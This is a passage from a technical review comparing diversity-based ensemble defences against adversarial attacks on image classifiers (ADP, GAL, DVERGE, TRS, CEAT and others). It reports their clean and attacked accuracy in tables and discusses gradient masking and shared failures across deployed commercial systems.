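ADP made the members less accurate, but averaging more than made up for it, as it does in random forests. However, the improvement on CIFAR-10 was only 22 of the 10,000 test images, which could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues instead found that ADP's clean accuracy was about one point below that of standard ensembles, and *TRS* reported a loss of 2.5 points.

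Pang and colleagues also reported a large gain in robustness. Under a ten-step white-box PGD attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 23.4% to 48.4% at a budget of 0.01 and from 6.6% to 30.4% at 0.02. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-100, where accuracy at 0.01 rose from 11.7% to 18.3%.

The entropy term alone (β = 0), which does not reward diversity directly, gave about four fifths of this gain. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 with that term was 43.2% at a budget of 0.01 and 26.8% at 0.02. Pang and colleagues point out that the term still makes the wrong-class probabilities more diverse. But it also lowers the members' confidence, and these results don't show how much each effect contributed.

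The attack was also weak because each of its ten steps was a tenth of the budget, so no pixel could move further than the budget in total. A pixel that started near the lowest permitted value could not reach the highest, even if the highest would have done the most damage.

### ADP under longer attacks and without gradients

Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested published defences with attacks adapted to each one. They included ADP as an example of an ensemble defence and concluded that it was not robust. According to a later review of the tests, the main change was running the attack for more steps.

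*TRS* reports that an ADP ensemble's accuracy fell as PGD took more steps. At a budget of 0.01, the ensemble kept 9.0% accuracy after 50 steps, 3.5% after 500 and 2.9% after 1,000. Pang and colleagues had reported 48.4% after ten steps for an ensemble from a different training run with the same settings. Yang and colleagues' standard ensembles kept 1.1–2.8% at this budget, so little of ADP's apparent advantage remained.

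A model can resist a short attack without being robust if its gradients are a poor guide to the perturbations that fool it. Researchers call this *gradient masking*. An attacker can still find these perturbations by running the attack for longer, using a different loss function, or computing the attack on another model.

In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, Gurevin and colleagues (2020) tested nine defences, including ADP, with attacks computed on another model. Their strongest attacker trains a surrogate to imitate the defended model, using all of its training images and its answers to queries. This attacker doesn't need the defended model's gradients, so gradient masking offers little protection. They also tested weaker attackers who had only 1% to 75% of the training images.

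ADP did slightly worse than an undefended network on CIFAR-10 and about the same on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing. Mahmood and colleagues could not explain the CIFAR-10 result, since ADP's clean accuracy was slightly higher than the undefended network's.

ADP thus failed against both kinds of attack that vulnerability diversity might have weakened. Pang and colleagues had found that adversarial examples transferred less between ADP's members than between standard ones, but Yang and colleagues found that most examples made for one ADP member still fooled another. Members can therefore have different second choices on clean images and still share weaknesses.

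### Ensembles whose members have different tasks

Tramèr and colleagues also examined whether a second ensemble defence was more robust than ADP. Verma and Swami (2019) had trained each member to answer a different yes-or-no question about the image. One member might separate cats, ships and trucks from all other classes, while another separates cats, dogs and birds from the rest. Each class then has its own pattern of answers, and the ensemble chooses the class whose pattern is closest to the members' outputs. If an attack changes only a few answers, the closest pattern may still be the right one, just as an error-correcting code can repair a damaged message.

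This design forces members to produce different outputs, and Verma and Swami hoped that it would also prevent attacks from transferring between them. They reported nearly 40% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same uniform grey, so no classifier could do better than guessing, which gives about 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. Tramèr and colleagues treat the result as a clear sign of gradient masking, since the attack had failed to find perturbations that must exist.

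Mahmood and colleagues report that a PGD attack with a loss function adapted to this defence then substantially reduced its accuracy. In their own tests on CIFAR-10, the defence did worse than an undefended network against every attacker who had at least a quarter of the training images. On Fashion-MNIST, it did 6.8 percentage points better than the undefended network on average.

*Buffer Zones*, a defence with several models, did much better in their study. Each model receives the image through its own secret transformation. The ensemble answers only if all the models agree, and otherwise marks the image as adversarial. Under one of the strongest attacks on CIFAR-10, the larger version scored 66.7 points higher than an undefended network. But its clean accuracy was 17.1 points lower, a far greater loss than DVERGE's.

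Unlike an averaging ensemble, Buffer Zones can decline to answer. Declining protects it directly and leaves the attacker with fewer labelled images for training a surrogate. Its score is therefore not evidence that averaging members with different weaknesses would work equally well.

### GAL: separating the gradients

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) introduced GAL, which acts on the members' input gradients, in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*. An attack on a member begins along the gradient of its loss, so if two members' gradients point in different directions, the first step of an attack on one should do less harm to the other.

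For each image, GAL adds this penalty to the training loss:

log[sum of exp(cos θᵢⱼ) over all pairs of members],

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the gradients of members i and j. The exponential gives more weight to the most similar pairs. With three members, the penalty is 1.40 if all three cosines are 0.3. If one pair has a cosine of 0.9 and the other two have 0, the total similarity is the same but the penalty is 1.50.

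The penalty keeps falling when a cosine drops below zero, so for two members it is lowest when their gradients point in opposite directions. A small change that lowers one member's loss then raises the other's. *TRS* criticises this because members trained this way may contradict each other instead of relying on different features.

GAL also controls the gradients only at the training images. The theory of transfer suggests that this is not enough to stop attacks from transferring, and they still transferred easily between two members of Yang and colleagues' GAL ensemble.

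### TRS: adding smoothness

TRS, short for *transferability reduced smooth*, is the training method that *TRS* derives from its bounds on transfer. It aims for the two conditions in those bounds, gradients at right angles and smoothness. For two members F and G, the added loss is

λₐ · |cos θ| + λ_b · max over x′ of [‖∇F(x′)‖ + ‖∇G(x′)‖],

where θ is the angle between the gradients of their losses at the training image, x′ is any image within a distance δ of it, and ∇F and ∇G are the gradients of the members' losses. The constants λₐ and λ_b set the weights of the two terms.

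The first term is lowest when the gradients are at right angles. Taking the absolute value of the cosine removes GAL's incentive for opposite gradients. (According to the upper bound on transfer, opposite gradients would actually give the most protection, so this choice serves to keep the members from contradicting each other.)

Smoothness is hard to control directly, so the second term instead limits the length of the gradients, and therefore how fast the loss can change. TRS searches near each training image for the point where the gradients are longest and penalises their length there. The search region starts small and grows during training. TRS averages the added loss over all pairs of members and combines it with their average cross-entropy loss.

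This search resembles adversarial training, which also looks for a bad point near each image. Adversarial training teaches the model to give the correct answer there, while TRS teaches it to have a loss that changes slowly. The effects can be similar, because a loss that is low on the clean image and changes slowly around it is also low on slightly perturbed versions. TRS therefore makes each member individually harder to fool, whatever features the others use.

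The extra search makes training slow. On one graphics card, a pass through CIFAR-10 took 33 seconds with ADP, 139 with GAL, 350 with DVERGE and 1,292 with TRS. Over the 200 passes used in the experiments, that is about 19 hours for DVERGE and 72 for TRS.

### Clean accuracy and transfer attacks

*TRS* compares the four methods under the same conditions, using ResNet-20 members on CIFAR-10. The test is independent for ADP, GAL and DVERGE, but TRS's designers ran the test and chose its settings.

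Their test with outside transfer attacks closely follows the one by Yang and colleagues, but uses 18 altered versions of each image instead of 30.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Transfer, ε = 0.01 | Transfer, ε = 0.03 | Transfer, ε = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.1% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 91.6% | 20.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 88.3% | 74.6% | 39.1% | 2.1% |
| DVERGE | 91.9% | 83.3% | 49.8% | 0.8% |
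| TRS | 86.7% | 82.3% | 65.8% | 26.7% |

All four methods lowered clean accuracy, but a larger loss did not reliably bring more robustness. ADP lost slightly more than DVERGE, and attacks at the usual budget of 0.03 reduced its accuracy to zero. GAL lost 5.8 points, more than twice as much as DVERGE, and was less robust than DVERGE at that budget.

The DVERGE results agree closely with those of its designers, as the next table shows. The white-box attack in both columns is 50-step PGD.

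| Test of three-member DVERGE | Yang and colleagues | *TRS* |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| Loss compared with standard training | 2.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Transfer attack, ε = 0.01 | 83.2% | 83.3% |
| Transfer attack, ε = 0.03 | 51.0% | 49.8% |
| White-box attack, ε = 0.01 | 37.4% | 37.1% |

This is good evidence that DVERGE's modest loss of clean accuracy and its protection against transfer are reproducible. But both teams used the same dataset, network design and training ε, so we can infer little from their agreement about larger networks or harder images.

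TRS's clean accuracy was 7.4 points below the standard ensemble's, and its error rate more than doubled, from 5.9% to 13.3%. *TRS* calls the loss negligible in its main text but acknowledges a slight sacrifice in an appendix. On MNIST, where standard training reached 99.5%, the loss was only 0.9 points, but the error rate still nearly tripled.

TRS would give higher overall accuracy than DVERGE when more than about a quarter of images carry transfer attacks at a budget of 0.03. At a budget of 0.01, DVERGE was more accurate both on clean images and under attack.

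TRS's higher robustness may partly reflect a different balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Yang and colleagues' eight-member DVERGE ensemble, trained with an ε of 0.07, had 89.2% clean accuracy and 71.3% accuracy under transfer attack at a strength of 0.03. Both figures are higher than the TRS ensemble's, though DVERGE needed more members. TRS's advantage is clearer at an attack strength of 0.07, where its accuracy was 26.7% and no DVERGE ensemble in Yang and colleagues' main test exceeded 11.2%.

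The number of attempts matters too. *TRS* also reports three other transfer attacks, each scored separately, at a budget of 0.05. DVERGE kept 32–38% accuracy under these attacks but only 14.4% when the attacker needed only one of the 18 versions to succeed. TRS kept 45–50% under the separate attacks and 45.5% under the 18 versions. The attacks and surrogates differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that DVERGE may be more vulnerable to an attacker who can try many perturbations.

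*TRS* also measured transfer between members at a budget of 0.04, again with 50-step PGD. Only DVERGE and TRS had low transfer rates. GAL did not, even though it trains the members' gradients to differ. The paper attributes this to GAL's lack of smoothness.

### White-box attacks

The next table shows results for the four methods under the longest white-box attack in the comparison, 1,000 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10. Changes in clean accuracy are relative to the standard ensemble in the previous comparison.

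| Method | What training makes different or controls | Change in clean accuracy | Accuracy at ε = 0.01 | Accuracy at ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | Probabilities of the wrong classes | −2.5 points | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| GAL | Directions of the members' gradients | −5.8 points | 7.8% | 0.3% |
| DVERGE | Features that mislead each member | −2.2 points | 35.7% | 8.8% |
| TRS | Directions and lengths of the gradients | −7.4 points | 50.2% | 14.5% |

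DVERGE and TRS lost less than two points of accuracy when the PGD attack grew from 50 to 1,000 steps. Their scores therefore don't depend on stopping PGD early, unlike ADP's original score.

*TRS* also used Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and is one of the attacks in AutoAttack, a standard test. TRS kept an average of 48.8% accuracy at a budget of 0.01 under one version of Auto-PGD. Under another, TRS kept 50.2% and DVERGE kept 37.6%. These results support the ranking in the table, but the other attacks in AutoAttack could find different weaknesses.

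The budgets in the table are also smaller than the usual 0.03. TRS kept about 15% accuracy at 0.02, and this would probably fall further at 0.03. DVERGE's accuracy fell to 2.2% at 0.03 in Yang and colleagues' test of a three-member ensemble. Neither method is a strong defence against an attacker with full access.

On CIFAR-100, TRS again did better than the other methods but offered limited protection. Its accuracy under 50-step PGD was 23.0% at a budget of 0.01, about twice DVERGE's, and 5.3% at 0.02. TRS's lead over DVERGE was largest on MNIST, where its accuracy at a budget of 0.15 was 85.1%, compared with 28.8% for DVERGE.

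### How much of TRS's robustness comes from diversity?

TRS combines a term that encourages different gradients with one that encourages smoothness. *TRS* reports ensembles trained with only one of these terms to separate their effects. The single-step attack in the table moves every pixel once, by the full budget. The Carlini–Wagner attack balances the size of the change against the chance of fooling the model, with no fixed budget.

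| Terms used in training (CIFAR-10) | Single-step attack, ε = 0.04 | 50-step PGD, ε = 0.02 | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different gradients only | 35.0% | 0.0% | 17.6% |
| Smoothness only | 9.3% | 13.8% | 43.0% |
| Both | 24.9% | 15.1% | 58.1% |

Making the gradients different gave the best result against the single-step attack but no protection against PGD, so testing with the single-step attack alone would have ranked the methods in the wrong order. DVERGE also did better than TRS under a single-step attack with a budget of 0.02, by 63.8% to 44.2%, but worse under PGD with the same budget. Plots of the models' decision boundaries suggest that this is because DVERGE ensembles were more robust along the gradient, the direction a single-step attack uses, while TRS ensembles were more stable in other directions.

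Under PGD, smoothness alone accounted for 13.8 of the 15.1 points of accuracy, and the gradient term added the other 1.3. The pattern was similar on MNIST, where accuracy at a budget of 0.15 was 80.7% with smoothness alone and 85.1% with both terms. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, however, the gradient term added 15 points. How much diversity contributed to robustness therefore depended on the attack.

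Most of TRS's resistance to PGD thus seems to come from members that are individually harder to fool. DVERGE's experiment with different layers is consistent with this, since the ensembles with the lowest transfer rates were the least robust.

The smoothness term in TRS works only if it covers the area around each training image. A version that penalised large gradients only at the training images themselves had 15.7% accuracy under 50-step PGD at 0.01, compared with 50.5% for the full method.

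These experiments report robustness but not clean accuracy, so they cannot show which term causes TRS's 7.4-point loss. Smoothness is a plausible cause, since it may keep a network from using fine patterns. But GAL has no smoothness term and still lost 5.8 points, so separating the gradients may also reduce clean accuracy. Training TRS with each term alone and measuring its clean accuracy would help show which term is responsible.

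## Can the two kinds of diversity be combined?

Training could in principle encourage different answers and different weaknesses at once, so that prediction diversity made up for the clean accuracy lost through vulnerability diversity. Most researchers who have combined methods have instead added adversarial training to a diversity method. Adversarial training makes each member individually harder to fool, so if such a combination works, that doesn't show that the two kinds of diversity are compatible.

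### Different answers and different weaknesses

Yang and colleagues discuss the combination only briefly. They call DVERGE "orthogonal" to ensemble methods that aim at accuracy, meaning it addresses a separate problem. They think combining it with such methods is a promising way to build a robust ensemble with higher accuracy, but they did not test this.

The two kinds of diversity can be combined in theory, because members that use features with independent noise have both. Their training losses may still conflict. DVERGE's loss tends to make every member confident and correct on clean images, and it penalises the lower confidence that a prediction-diversity term would encourage in some members.

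ADP's kind of diversity would not remove the tension. In an ensemble of three, ADP favours a probability of about 0.59 for the correct class, which gives a cross-entropy loss of 0.53, compared with 0.01 at a probability of 0.99. However, lower confidence need not change the predicted class, so the effect on accuracy has to be tested experimentally.

### Locally independent training

Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, come closest to measuring both kinds of diversity in the same ensembles. They call two models f and g locally independent if a small change to the input that raises g as fast as possible leaves f unchanged. For a small step ε along the gradient of g, the change in f is

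f(x + ε∇g(x)) − f(x) ≈ ε · ∇f(x) · ∇g(x).

This is zero when the two gradients are at right angles. Locally independent training therefore minimises

(sum of the members' prediction losses) + λ · (sum of E[cos² θ] over all pairs of members),

where θ is the angle between two members' gradients and λ sets the weight of the penalty. TRS later used a similar term, but with the gradients of the members' losses instead of their outputs.

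Ross and colleagues compared the method with separate training from random starting weights, negative correlation learning and several other methods. The members were small networks with one hidden layer of 256 units, and the tasks were yes-or-no questions about tables of data. They used validation data to choose the number of members and any penalty weight for each method.

The table gives each ensemble's AUC, error correlation and gradient similarity. The AUC is the chance that the ensemble scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Error correlation measures prediction diversity, and gradient similarity (the average cos² θ) is a rough indicator of shared weaknesses. A lower value of either means more diversity.

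| Dataset | Separate training: AUC / error correlation / gradient similarity | Negative correlation learning | Locally independent training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1.00 / 1.0 / 0.9 | 1.00 / 1.0 / 0.8 | 1.00 / 0.9 / 0.0 |
| Ionosphere | 0.95 / 0.9 / 1.0 | 0.96 / 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.98 / 0.3 / 0.0 |
| Sonar | 0.91 / 0.9 / 1.0 | 0.91 / 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.92 / 0.5 / 0.0 |
| SPECTF | 0.80 / 0.9 / 1.0 | 0.80 / 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.81 / 0.4 / 0.0 |
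| Electricity | 0.87 / 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.87 / 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.87 / 0.9 / 0.3 |

On Ionosphere, Sonar and SPECTF, separating the gradients also made the members' errors much less alike without lowering the AUC. An ensemble can therefore have both kinds of diversity, at least when its networks are small.

An ensemble can also have one kind of diversity without much of the other. On the Electricity dataset, locally independent training lowered gradient similarity to 0.3, but the errors stayed almost fully correlated. Negative correlation learning lowered error correlation to 0.4 but left gradient similarity at 0.6. Both methods gave the same AUC.

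Ross and colleagues describe one way this can happen. Real inputs often vary in only a few of the mathematically possible directions. Two models can then have gradients at right angles overall and still give the same answers on all realistic inputs, because they differ only in directions in which the data never vary. Images are an example, since most combinations of pixel values don't look like photographs. An attacker can change an image in these unused directions, so models that agree on clean images may still have different weaknesses.

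The benefit for accuracy depended on how tightly the training data constrained the models. In one task, the ensembles predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. With more than a million records, separate training and locally independent training both reached an AUC of 0.750, and negative correlation learning reached 0.753. With only 1,000 records, the figures were 0.684 for separate training, 0.697 for negative correlation learning and 0.711 for locally independent training. Ross and colleagues suggest that when the dataset is small, more models can fit it equally well but differ elsewhere.

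They saw the same pattern when they trained on the half of each dataset closest to its centre and tested on the rest. On Ionosphere, the AUC was then 0.87 with separate training, 0.90 with negative correlation learning and 0.96 with locally independent training.

Negative correlation learning was also hard to tune. With a low weight on diversity, the members were no different from separately trained ones, and with a high weight, one member of a pair always predicted "yes" and the other always "no". Locally independent training changed more gradually with the weight, but it is limited because inputs with D features allow at most D gradients at right angles to each other.

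Ross and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks, so their results show that the gradients were separated, but not that fewer attacks transferred. GAL's failure shows that separating gradients does not guarantee a lower transfer rate. Ross and colleagues also used the kind of network that gains from prediction diversity, whereas prediction diversity often harms large image classifiers.

### Focal diversity and other combinations

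In *Deep Neural Network Ensembles against Deception*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2019) at the Georgia Institute of Technology approached the question by choosing teams from existing models. They used the kappa statistic, which measures how far two models' successes and failures coincide beyond chance, and looked for teams with low kappa, whose members fail on different clean images. They then tested these teams with adversarial examples computed on one target network, a MobileNet. The table gives their ImageNet results, with attacked accuracy averaged over twelve attacks.

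| Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on attacks made for MobileNet |
|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 alone | 73.5% | 89.2% |
| VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 92.8% |
| VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50, Inception V3 | 75.5% | 89.3% |
| VGG-16, ResNet-50, Inception V3 (lowest kappa for its size) | 80.5% | 95.1% |

The low-kappa team did best on both measures, but this is weak evidence that the two kinds of diversity occur together. The comparison includes only three teams, and Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary. Inception V3 alone was 89.2% accurate on the attacked images because the attacker had targeted a different network. Accuracy was also higher on attacked images than on clean ones, which suggests that the images chosen for attack were easier to classify. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a white-box attacker can target a fixed team like any other model.

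The group later found that the team with the best kappa score sometimes did no better than a randomly chosen one (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Promoting High Diversity Ensemble Learning with EnsembleBench*). The paper's *focal diversity* measures address this by scoring a team on the inputs that one chosen member, the focal model, gets wrong. A high score means the other members tend not to share that member's mistakes. Focal diversity is still a form of prediction diversity.

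Wu, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Learning Heterogeneity for Boosting Ensemble Robustness*, used focal diversity to choose teams of object detectors, and report better results on both ordinary and attacked images. They also give a formula for how much a small perturbation can raise the average loss of N members:

vulnerability ∝ (σ/√N) · √(1 + (2/N) · sum of the gradient correlations over all pairs),

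where σ measures the typical size of a member's gradient. For three members, the result is 0.58σ if the gradients are uncorrelated, 0.82σ if every correlation is 0.5, and σ if all the gradients are the same.

The vulnerability in the formula depends on how similar the members' gradients are, but focal diversity measures how similar their errors are. Choosing members that make different errors therefore lowers this vulnerability only if those members also have different gradients, and the Electricity results show that the link between the two can be weak.

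*Hierarchical Pruning of Deep Ensembles with Focal Diversity* (2023) proves that the size of perturbation an ensemble is guaranteed to withstand is at least as large as that of its weakest member. The ensemble may still be less robust than its best member by this measure.

*Saliency Diversified Deep Ensemble for Robustness to Adversaries* (Bogun, Kostadinov and Borth, 2021) adds a second diversity term to DVERGE. The added term penalises members whose probabilities for the correct class are sensitive to the same pixels. On MNIST, with three small LeNet-5 networks, clean accuracy stayed at 99.4%, and accuracy under white-box PGD with a budget of 0.3 rose from 10.6% to 54.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, clean accuracy fell from 91.8% with DVERGE alone to 91.6% with the added term.

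Their PGD attack took only ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, the same weak setting that had made ADP look robust. On CIFAR-10 they used the same very large budget of 0.3, which left every method with less than 3% accuracy. Both terms target weaknesses, and neither rewards different answers on clean images, so the experiment doesn't test the combination that Yang and colleagues proposed.

None of these studies settles whether the two kinds of diversity can be combined in image classifiers. Ross and colleagues measured both in small networks but did not attack the networks. The work on focal diversity selected from already trained models instead of training the same networks with and without each kind of diversity.

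### DVERGE with adversarial training

There is more evidence on adversarial training. Yang and colleagues combined it with DVERGE by training each member i to minimise

E[λ · (sum of L(fᵢ; x′ⱼ, yₛ) over the other members j) + max over δ of L(fᵢ; xₛ + δ, yₛ)].

The first part is DVERGE's loss and the second is the adversarial training loss, in which δ is the worst perturbation of size at most 8/255. The constant λ balances the two and was 1 in the main experiment. The table compares this combination with each method alone, for ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10.

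| Test | DVERGE | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 91.3% / 91.9% / 91.1% | 77.2% / 78.6% / 79.4% | 81.4% / 83.4% / 85.0% |
| Transfer attack, ε = 0.03 | 51.0% / 55.0% / 65.0% | 73.2% / 73.8% / 74.9% | 75.3% / 76.6% / 76.8% |
| Transfer attack, ε = 0.07 | 1.5% / 3.2% / 11.2% | 62.7% / 63.3% / 63.9% | 62.6% / 61.7% / 57.9% |
| White-box attack, ε = 0.01 | 37.4% / 47.7% / 56.5% | 69.1% / 69.6% / 70.9% | 71.4% / 73.2% / 72.3% |
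| White-box attack, ε = 0.03 | 2.2% / 5.2% / 10.7% | 48.2% / 48.5% / 48.9% | 44.1% / 42.2% / 40.8% |

Adding DVERGE to adversarial training raised clean accuracy by 4.2 to 5.6 percentage points. At the usual budget of 0.03, accuracy under transfer attack rose by 1.9 to 2.8 points, but white-box accuracy fell by 4.1 to 8.1 points. The white-box results at 0.01 stayed the same when Yang and colleagues increased the number of attack steps from 50 to 1,000, so they do not depend on the attack being short.

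The combined ensemble's higher accuracy under transfer attack comes from its higher clean accuracy. With eight members, an attack with a budget of 0.03 lowered the combined ensemble's accuracy by 8.2 points and the adversarially trained ensemble's by only 4.5, but the combined ensemble started 5.6 points higher. At a budget of 0.07, the combined ensemble's extra loss was larger than this initial lead.

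The combination's clean accuracy was 6 to 10 points lower than that of DVERGE alone. Its overall accuracy would be higher than DVERGE's once about 28–34% of images carried transfer attacks with a budget of 0.03.

Yang and colleagues attribute the results to the networks' limited capacity. A network of fixed size that learns more of the robust features favoured by adversarial training has less capacity left for the non-robust ones that DVERGE allows. More non-robust features would raise clean accuracy but make the ensemble easier to fool with large white-box perturbations, as the table shows.

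They tested the balance by lowering λ to 0.5 in the ensemble of eight. Clean accuracy fell, and robustness to large perturbations rose.

The number of members also changes the balance, because DVERGE's loss is a sum over the other members. The sum has two terms for an ensemble of three, four for five and seven for eight, while the adversarial loss always has one. At λ = 1, DVERGE's loss has more weight in larger ensembles. Keeping the three-member balance would require a λ of 0.5 with five members and about 0.29 with eight. The added weight probably explains much of the rise in clean accuracy and the fall in white-box accuracy as members were added.

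The results fit the explanation that limited capacity causes the conflict, but they don't establish it, because changing the weights in a loss shifts the balance between its two aims even in a network with capacity to spare. Training larger networks with the same loss would be a better test. If limited capacity is the cause, the conflict should shrink.

The two methods also differ in how Yang and colleagues computed the adversarial examples, so some of the difference in results may not come from DVERGE. They computed the examples against the whole ensemble for plain adversarial training and against each member for the combination, because these settings gave each method its best robustness.

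A simpler method might produce a similar trade-off, since adversarial training with a smaller budget would probably also raise clean accuracy and accuracy under small attacks while lowering accuracy under large ones. Yang and colleagues did not include an ensemble trained this way, so we can't tell how much diversity contributed to the result. Here too, we don't have the members' individual clean accuracy.

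### Later adversarially trained ensembles

*Learning from Peers* introduced *collaborative ensemble adversarial training*, or CEAT, and compared it with adversarially trained versions of earlier methods. CEAT uses disagreement to decide which images matter most. When it trains one member of three, it gives each image the weight

exp(μ · |h₂ − h₃|),

where h₂ and h₃ are the probabilities that the other two members give to the correct class. With μ = 1, the weight is 1 if both give 0.9, and 2.2 if one gives 0.9 and the other 0.1. In the second case, the member in training may decide whether the ensemble is right.

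The weight multiplies a penalty on how much the member's output changes under attack. A similar term, with its own constant λ, weights the member's error on clean images. CEAT therefore trains the remaining member harder on images where the others disagree, but does not reward disagreement itself.

The next table gives results for ensembles of three ResNet-20 networks. It adds two methods. LAFED makes the members' internal features less similar, and FASTEN uses information from earlier stages of training. Both attacks have a budget of 0.031, and AutoAttack is the stronger of the two.

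| Adversarially trained ensemble | CIFAR-10: clean | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | CIFAR-100: clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.2% | 46.0% | 36.1% | 60.0% | 15.8% |
| GAL | 79.6% | 42.6% | 34.7% | 57.5% | 16.0% |
| TRS | 80.4% | 45.7% | 39.1% | 54.0% | 18.1% |
| DVERGE | 85.4% | 48.7% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 18.9% |
| LAFED | 86.9% | 49.2% | 46.0% | 59.3% | 21.5% |
| FASTEN | 81.2% | 51.4% | 47.7% | 53.9% | 22.3% |
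| CEAT, more weight on clean images | 89.1% | 52.1% | 46.7% | 63.9% | 24.2% |
| CEAT, more weight on attacked images | 85.7% | 59.3% | 51.8% | 59.9% | 27.7% |

CEAT had the best figures in every column, but no single setting was best in all of them. On CIFAR-10, moving weight from clean to attacked images lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points and raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 5.0. CEAT's lead over FASTEN was 7.8 points under PGD but 4.0 under AutoAttack, so the PGD results alone would overstate its advantage.

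Most of CEAT's lead under PGD came from its basic training procedure, which is ordinary adversarial training against the whole ensemble with a separate optimiser for each member. Without CEAT's extra terms, this procedure gave 85.5% clean accuracy and 56.4% accuracy under PGD, well above every earlier method in the table. The extra terms added only 0.2 points of clean accuracy and 2.9 points under PGD.

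This also casts doubt on the value of the older diversity terms in adversarially trained ensembles. The comparison isn't controlled, because ADP, GAL and TRS used one shared optimiser for all members, and DVERGE, LAFED and FASTEN computed their adversarial examples against single members. But it provides no evidence that these methods improved on ordinary adversarial training of the whole ensemble.

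Differences between laboratories support the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues' three-member ensemble with plain adversarial training had 77.2% clean accuracy, 8 percentage points less than the plain ensemble in *Learning from Peers*, although both used ResNet-20 networks and nearly the same budget. The training recipe made a larger difference than adding DVERGE did.

*Learning from Peers* also tried to make the members more diverse by mixing three designs, ResNet-20, ResNet-26 and ResNet-32. Clean accuracy fell by 0.9 points for CEAT and 2.4 for LAFED but rose by 1.1 for FASTEN. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose by 0.6 to 1.0 points for all three. The added networks were deeper, so the small gain in robustness may have come from their size.

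The comparison leaves out two other adversarially trained ensembles, *Synergy-of-Experts* (2022) and iGAT, the method from *Understanding and Improving Ensemble Adversarial Defense*. Scores from separate papers would not show how CEAT ranks against these two, because results depend heavily on the training recipe.

### A two-by-two experiment

A direct test would be to train the same ensemble four ways: with neither diversity term, with a term for prediction diversity, with a term for vulnerability diversity, and with both. The Jensen gap is a natural choice for the first term and DVERGE's loss for the second. All four versions should also train on clean images. DVERGE normally leaves these out, so adding the Jensen gap to it would otherwise add clean images as well.

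The effect of combining the terms is then

(both − vulnerability only) − (prediction only − neither).

For clean accuracy, this compares what the prediction term adds when the vulnerability term is present with what it adds alone. Suppose the ensemble scores 94.0% with neither term, 94.4% with only the prediction term and 91.5% with only the vulnerability term. If the terms don't affect each other, the prediction term should still add 0.4 points when the vulnerability term is present, so the ensemble with both should score 91.9%. The table uses these invented figures.

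| Clean accuracy with both terms | Combined effect | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 90.5% | −1.4 points | Conflict: each term makes the other more costly or less useful. |
| 91.9% | 0 | Independence: the separate effects simply add up. |
| 93.0% | +1.1 points | Mutual help: averaging recovers accuracy that the vulnerability term had cost. |

The ensemble's clean accuracy alone would not explain the result, so the experiment should also report each member's clean accuracy, how often the members disagree on clean images, the transfer rate between members, and white-box accuracy. If the members become less accurate without disagreeing more, they may have run out of capacity or good features. If they disagree more but the ensemble doesn't improve, the added disagreement is probably on images that the ensemble already classified correctly.

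The terms could help each other on one measure and conflict on another. For example, the prediction term might restore clean accuracy but raise the transfer rate from 5% to 20%, undoing much of DVERGE's reduction in transfer. White-box attacks should include a budget of 0.01, because DVERGE's accuracy at 0.03 is already so low that a further loss would be hard to see.

Two network sizes are necessary, for instance ResNet-20 and the much larger WideResNet-28-10. If the two terms conflict in the small network but not in the large one, that would support the capacity account. But the prediction term may lower the large network's accuracy by itself. The ensemble with both terms would then also score lower, even without a conflict, and only comparing it with the other three versions would show this.

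DVERGE's results vary between runs, so detecting effects of about a point would require several training runs per version. Five runs of each version would mean ten runs with DVERGE's loss for each network size. Yang and colleagues needed 10.5 hours to train three ResNet-20 networks, so ten such runs would take a little over four days on one graphics card. The larger networks would take much longer.

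## Shared errors and shared weaknesses in pools of existing models

Most models in use were built separately, by people who had no plan to combine them. Several research groups have measured how often such models fail together, both on ordinary inputs and under attack. A set of models studied this way is called a pool. Each model in a pool answers on its own, whereas an ensemble averages its models' outputs, so the question is how many models fail together, not whether a combined answer is right.

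Shared errors matter whenever a person depends on several models. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of three companies that each wrongly reject two of ten good job candidates. If all three reject the same two, those two have no chance of a job. If no two companies reject the same candidate, every candidate still has at least two companies left. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases.

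### Commercial systems that fail on the same inputs

Toups and colleagues looked for such overlaps in an audit of commercial systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The audit used eleven datasets to test three competing systems on each of three tasks: recognising emotions in faces, recognising spoken commands, and judging whether a text is positive or negative.

If the three systems failed independently, the share of inputs on which they all fail would be the product of their error rates. On one spoken-command dataset, the error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%, so all three would fail on about 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%. Joint failures were more common than expected under independence on all eleven datasets.

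The overlap persisted as the systems improved. When a system became more accurate from one year to the next, only about 10% of the mistakes it corrected were on inputs that both competitors also got wrong, although such inputs had made up 27% of its earlier mistakes. On one set of Chinese reviews, Amazon's system corrected 78 joint failures and created 78 new ones.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

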